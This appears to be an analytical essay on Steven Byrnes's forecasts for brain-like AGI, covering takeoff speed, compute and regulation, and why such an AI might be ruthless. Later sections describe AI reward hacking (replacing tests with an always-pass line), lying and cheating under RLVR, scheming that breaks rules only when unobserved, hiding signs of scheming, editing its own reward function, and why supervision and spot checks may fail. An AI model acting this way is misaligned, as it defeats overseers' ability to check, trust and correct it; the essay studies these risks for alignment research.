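Byrnes had already listed a similar scenario as the most likely way for his hardware estimate to be badly wrong. In it, researchers miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with scale. In *Foom & Doom 1*, however, he expects them to find most of the efficiency gains while the technology still looks irrelevant. He argues that nobody would sit through a year-long training run if a few months of work could make it much faster. This argument is convincing for ordinary engineering improvements but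 less so for a missing principle, because researchers may not know there is one to look for.

Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and some played fairly well using imitation and human rules of thumb. For AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computation. This assumes that each tenfold increase in computation improves a program by two to four standard deviations of human skill. For AI in general, he expects about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

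On the other hand, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress. Still, if the first human-level system needed only ten H100s, even a 300-fold increase in computing power wouldn't delay Byrnes's scenario for long, because large AI companies have far more than the 3,000 H100s required. The same increase would be a serious obstacle if the first system filled a data centre.

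Greenblatt also thinks developers could add a great deal of imitation to a brain-like algorithm and get useful results sooner, which would smooth out the takeoff. Byrnes disagrees. He imagines giving a person, Alice, a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks the module would hinder her understanding, because without it she can ask Bob what he means. He expects any system that relies on imitation to be no better than an LLM, and so not to count as the start of the takeoff. Greenblatt replied that the question is whether developers can find *some* use for imitation data, not whether the brain's unmodified algorithm can use it.

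Byrnes then compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this implies LLMs will automate a large share of human work before a new method, using vast computing resources, overtakes them over a year or two. That is hard to reconcile with a small team surprising a world much like today's. Greenblatt's argument is stronger here, though Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect.

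Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group builds powerful AI. Two weeks is near the bottom of Byrnes's range, so this low figure is not a flat rejection of his forecast. Greenblatt expects takeoff to take roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range. They disagree more about whether a small group could do it with few resources and without warning.

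The commenter who suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine twenty innovations also argued that an AI with only a few of them should already do something, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful. Such an AI might perhaps be a very expensive AGI or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and finding the remaining innovations could take years. Byrnes answered that an AI missing essential parts wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't, so nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly complete. Someone else supported him with the example of a steam engine. Steam engines developed from cruder engines that worked, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may get nothing out of it until the last piece is in.

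The commenter asked why most of the hard work should come before that threshold. Byrnes's answer depends partly on where he puts the threshold. As LLMs improve, a new kind of AI has to do more before it stands out, which shortens the time between its first impressive result and superintelligence. But this also means researchers could watch the new AI improve for years while everyone else ignored it.

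### What the history of LLMs suggests

Greenblatt's efficiency bottleneck matters most if learning algorithms keep improving long after they first work. Byrnes looked for evidence of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He concluded that, apart from the transformer and getting its settings right, changes to the core learning algorithm had probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. In the first version of the post, he estimated a gain of three to five times, but he raised the figure after readers listed improvements he had missed.

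The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold gain overall. Byrnes thinks the method is misleading because the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with scale. Suppose the advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, Epoch AI's method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved them.

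Byrnes relied on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained small models with and without various innovations. In a revised version of the paper, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6.

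In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the original estimate, largely accepted the point about scale. But he noted that the experiments were tiny and that the researchers had extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. His best guess was that, counting better data and later stages of training, the computation needed still falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

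Patel and Han separated the effects of data and algorithms in a September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better methods reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12. This fits Byrnes's figure, but many of the methods exist to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that can't be measured in small models.

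Byrnes takes this history as mild support for a sudden takeoff. If researchers quickly get close to the best that a learning algorithm can do, they won't need thousands of person-years to refine the next one. He adds that much of the progress in LLMs came from better data, which brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on in the same way, and that training runs that need little computing power would let researchers try out ideas much faster.

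The evidence suggests that big gains come from rare new designs, but it doesn't show that the first brain-like AI will be nearly as efficient as the brain. If refinement improves efficiency by less than a factor of ten, an AI that starts out 1,000 times less efficient than the brain will stay far behind until someone has another major idea. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, and concluded that larger developers gain more from such innovations. If the next algorithm's advantage also grows with scale, a team with ten chips might not notice how good it is.

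### Rules that would miss it

If Byrnes is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He therefore thinks that knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running would help governments only marginally. Researchers would do the work that matters by trying out small models and publishing their results, and he considers regulation of that work too unlikely to be worth discussing.

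New York's RAISE Act, for example, would not cover a university group or a start-up with ten chips. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Rules that apply when a company releases a product might also miss the new AI. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have finished testing, since a project this cheap has little need for early revenue.

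Byrnes also worries about campaigns to pause AI that focus on LLMs. Researchers trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies, and he says nearly all those he can think of already describe their work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness".

These conclusions depend on an efficient algorithm arriving early. If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous version will need a large cluster, and governments that monitor data centres could have a year or more to find it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also expects limits on computing power to remain useful for controlling training, but it is much less confident about controlling trained models, which might fit on a consumer GPU. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that even if only a few closely watched companies could train an AGI, he expected someone to leak the finished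 model sooner or later, and many people could then afford to modify it.

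## Why Byrnes expects such an AI to be ruthless

If tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, its goals would matter a great deal. Byrnes expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it get what it wants, and not to care whether anyone, including its builders, lives or dies. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, he agrees with most alignment researchers that today's LLMs are generally nice and that this probably isn't an act. He thinks the two kinds of AI get their motives from different sources.

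### Learning from people without copying them

When the next letter in an LLM's pretraining data is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that situation. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because he thinks nothing in the brain works that way. When you predict what a friend will say, you are predicting sounds, and there is no simple way to convert those into the commands your larynx needs to produce them. People copy each other only when they want to. You may take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, but you become less likely to if someone you despise does. An LLM's copying doesn't depend on any such desire, and the model picks up human habits and desires along with the behaviour.

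Byrnes illustrates learning without copying with an imagined man called Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets an ice cream after a few minutes. An observer with no social instincts would learn how to get ice cream, and would join the queue if they already liked it. But watching Ahmed wouldn't make them want to do what he does, or care whether he enjoyed it. Understanding his feelings wouldn't make them care either, since hunters also think about what an animal wants before they kill it. Most people would respond to Ahmed's feelings, perhaps by feeling sorry for him if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes this to innate drives in the brain's reward function, and he expects a brain-like AI to lack them unless someone writes them in.

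Byrnes makes a more general argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how an AI could found companies or invent sciences. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it is a consequentialist, meaning that it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. This search tends to produce extreme actions even when the aim is mild. For example, an AI that wants someone to be happy will look for the surest way to make them happy, which might be drugging them by force.

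A commenter asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes answered that conventional programming is another, but that he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He added that he would probably have heard of any other serious candidate. That is weak support for such a broad claim. This weakness matters less for brain-like AGI, because an agent like MuZero searches for whatever earns reward. Byrnes also appeals to the experience of people who built such agents in the 2010s and found that they exploited any loophole they could.

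### What more RLVR does to an LLM

Byrnes sorts an LLM's behaviour into three kinds: sincere (decent and likely to stay so), treacherous (decent until betrayal is advantageous) and messy (such as incoherent or grumpy). Pretraining produces far more sincere behaviour than treacherous, because nice behaviour in internet text rarely turns out to be a plot. Human feedback then removes most of the messy behaviour, but raters can't tell sincere behaviour from treacherous, so the ratio between them doesn't change. For example, if pretraining produced 48% sincere, 2% treacherous and 50% messy behaviour, removing all the messy behaviour would leave 96% sincere and 4% treacherous, the same ratio of 24 to 1.

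RLVR rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share. He based this partly on his general argument and partly on reports from heavy users in 2025 that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. He thinks developers can reduce the harm by fixing faulty training tasks, but doubts they can eliminate it. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already made Claude 4 cheat much less than Claude 3.7. Byrnes replied that developers can train away obvious cheating like any other visible fault, but he worries about an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do something irreversible.

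By the same reasoning, the user reports only weakly support his prediction. They describe lying and cheating that people noticed, whereas the AI he fears would seem sincere until it could gain by betraying people. His prediction therefore depends mostly on his general argument.

### How the motives go wrong

An RL agent learns from what its reward function scores, which may not be what the programmer intended. Suppose the function rewards an AI when its software passes a set of tests. The AI can write software that works, or it can replace the tests with a line that always reports success, and it gets the same reward either way. Researchers often discussed such failures before ChatGPT. Many then stopped worrying, because LLMs usually understand what people mean. Byrnes expects the problem to return with brain-like AGI, because knowing what its programmers intended doesn't give an AI a reason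 to want it.

Several commenters suggested letting an LLM decide the reward, using instructions in plain language. Byrnes answered that human feedback works on LLMs because it only slightly adjusts a model that is already capable, often with a penalty for changing too much. If an LLM is trained too hard to score well with a learned judge, it exploits flaws in the judge and may end up printing "bean bean bean". He says a slight adjustment wouldn't be enough for brain-like AGI, because all of its behaviour has to come from reward. He expects that training it hard on an LLM's judgments would produce an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong thing.

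A well-chosen reward function can also come too late to affect a choice, because the agent judges a plan with its value function before acting and the reward function responds only afterwards. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person never experiences that reward because they value staying free of the drug. Some people even change their own rewards, like an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but programmers would have trouble predicting an AI that could do the same to the reward function they wrote.

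Byrnes thinks most mistakes of this kind correct themselves, because a brain-like AI keeps learning from reward as it acts. He makes two exceptions. Correction comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as editing the reward function or building another AGI. An agent can also prevent correction by deliberately avoiding an experience, like the person refusing the drug. He says LLM researchers see the danger in many other cases because they imagine a model that stops learning before its release.

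Continued learning also changes the AI's motives. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come up with new ideas, keep those that work and build on them, as scientists do. Its picture of the world will change, and it will think of options that had not come up when its earlier values formed. An AI with good intentions today could therefore lose them without anyone changing its code.

One popular proposal is to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones. Byrnes doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy, and he thinks today's LLMs aren't competent enough to make much difference. A supervisor would also have to learn the stronger AI's new ideas to assess them, and learning them could change the supervisor's motives. He doesn't think spot checks would work either. If an AI has spent six months planning a company, each decision depends on what it has learned along the way,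 and a supervisor that sees only one decision would have to redo much of the work to judge it. This is a good reason to doubt that a supervisor could tell whether a plan was wise, but it applies less to plain theft, which is often recognisable without that background.

### The reward for not getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, he says that nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist. He argues that all such functions will eventually lead to scheming, because a penalty for lying in practice punishes only the lies that are caught.

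Suppose an AI has 100 chances to break a rule. Each time it does, it gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses 5 if somebody does. An AI that never breaks the rule scores 0. If people would notice every violation, an AI that cares only about not getting caught never breaks the rule either, so both get the same reward. Now suppose people would miss 10 of the 100 violations, and the second AI knows which ones. It breaks the rule those ten times and scores 10. Since training strengthens whatever earns more, it now favours the AI that cares only about not getting caught.

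But the AI has to be good at spotting safe chances. If it misjudges a fraction *e* of them, each attempt earns (1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 1 − 6*e* on average, which is a loss if it is wrong more than one time in six. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* similarly argued that an AI may do better by following the rules if safe chances are rare and punishments heavy. The commenter added that people who only pretended to care about their friends would end up with fewer of them, and that developers can examine an AI's internal workings, which friends can't do to each other.

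Byrnes replied that a ruthless AI can also follow the rules whenever that benefits it, so an honest AI can at best do equally well. He also doubts that looking inside the AI would solve the problem. If developers found scheming, training again in the same way would produce it again, and penalising the signs would teach the AI to hide them. His first argument is convincing for an AI that is already good at judging risk, but less so for the early stages of training, when honest habits might form first and the AI would have no reason to abandon them if ruthlessness did no better. Byrnes expects dishonest habits to form early instead, through small violations that go unnoticed, so the outcome depends a lot on how good the early supervision is.

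A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and that nobody would know if he pressed it. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of what happened to the aliens would itself be painful. An AI with a behaviourist reward function would not find that thought painful.

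His explanation is that the brain learns to detect other people, starting from innate cues such as faces and voices. The detector also responds to thoughts about people who are far away, but it updates only when people are present, so people don't learn from secret betrayals that absent friends don't matter. Byrnes at first drew a general link between pausing such updates and being kind. By July 2026, he had decided that this was a mistake and that kindness depends on the reward responding to beliefs about whether others are happy.

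### Borrowing from human instincts

Byrnes therefore wants to work out how human social instincts produce compassion and then write a reward function with a similar effect. He thinks the genome does this with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on RL will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also says that studying how the brain's steering system guides its learning system will produce some of the most relevant insights for alignment.

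Byrnes had already warned in his 2022 series that an AI won't grow up in a human body or culture, or at human speed, so the same drives might not lead to the same behaviour. He took up the practical problems in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), after four months of trying to apply his theory to AGI. He would start with two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" does the same when the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride and a wish to live up to shared norms. He would probably leave out the spiteful versions that people feel towards enemies.

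An AI motivated only by sympathy could strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. One that wants approval could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes would restrain both impulses, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be. The AI's concern for others might also be too narrow or too broad, so that it cares no more about people than people do about bacteria, or spends its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

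Byrnes went back and forth on whether human honesty depends on the slight chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence might not face. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him. But the thought of being caught worries him even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he's right. He concludes that he is mostly protecting his pride in being honest, and that such pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power if it develops in the right way. His evidence is his own introspection, and he has never had that kind of power.

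He is also unsure when the drives should stop learning. If they keep updating from examples of good and bad behaviour, the AI will eventually reach situations where the examples mislead it. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing and the old lessons will lose their meaning. He leans towards letting them keep learning.

His favourite option is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would dislike being confused, take pride in working things out and telling people the truth, and advise them on how to protect the world from other superintelligences. "I hate it and expect it to fail", he writes, but he likes the alternatives even less. One of his worries is that people would ignore the AI's good advice. He has rough ideas for how to build parts of it, such as finding the AI's own concepts of human emotions and connecting them to its reward. He says these fall very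 far short of a plan with stated assumptions and ways to test them. His next project is to study how differences in innate drives give people different personalities.

### Where he disagrees with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for many years that superintelligence would kill everyone. Byrnes also expects disaster by default but is more hopeful about finding a solution, for three reasons.

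One argument is that programmers will have more direct control than evolution had. Evolution could only shape people's innate drives, which then shaped their desires over a lifetime. AI programmers will write the reward function themselves, so one fewer step can go wrong. A commenter thought programmers would more likely train the reward function on examples, which would restore the extra step. Byrnes agrees that they might try this, but he expects it to fail.

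Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than how things turn out in the end. An AI that only wants people to have power eventually might imprison them, take over and hand the power back later, but an AI that wants them to keep power throughout could not do this. A commenter doubted that such preferences would last, because an AI that objects only to committing murder itself might build a successor with no such objection, just as people who are disgusted by insects may be glad to have someone else pick them up. Byrnes's example partly avoids this problem, because a successor could share the goal of keeping people in power. Other commenters said he had misread Yudkowsky as expecting AIs to care only about the distant future, and he added a caveat to the post.

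Finally, he thinks the target is less narrow. An AI that can have such preferences doesn't need to know exactly what the best future looks like. It could hand power to an institution, or to a long process of public deliberation, and accept the result. Byrnes also doubts that there is a precise scale for judging futures, on which a small error would ruin everything.

### Whether developers could keep the imitation

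Greenblatt expects developers to build LLMs into any system like MuZero. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that human feedback and methods for inspecting and containing LLMs should carry over to such a system. A commenter on the 2026 post was moderately optimistic for a similar reason. The commenter thought developers could give an LLM a good character and keep training that character as the AI learns, and put the chance of this working at more than one half.

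Byrnes replied that if AIs are to keep inventing new fields without human help, something has to decide which ideas they keep, or their errors will accumulate. He argues that whatever makes that decision serves as an objective, and that the more the AIs learn from it, the more it dilutes the niceness they got from imitating people. For the same reason, he doesn't recommend building AGI from LLMs as a safer route. He thinks that if this worked at all, it would probably be by removing whatever keeps LLMs safe today.

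The commenter answered that character training could remain a fixed share of the learning, so that nothing would dilute it, and that AIs might interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, as people do. This is a gap in Byrnes's argument, because a rule for choosing good ideas doesn't have to be the only influence on an AI's motives. But someone or something would have to judge whether the AI's character was still good, and an AI that could fool the judge would earn the same reward as a sincere one.

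Another commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if RL came to dominate training and the models still weren't ruthless. Byrnes said he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR and got a decent AI. He would "probably" be confused if RLVR made a model's reasoning unreadable in any language and the model stayed decent. Today's LLMs all begin with pretraining and mostly still reason in readable text, so their good behaviour isn't yet evidence against his view by either test.
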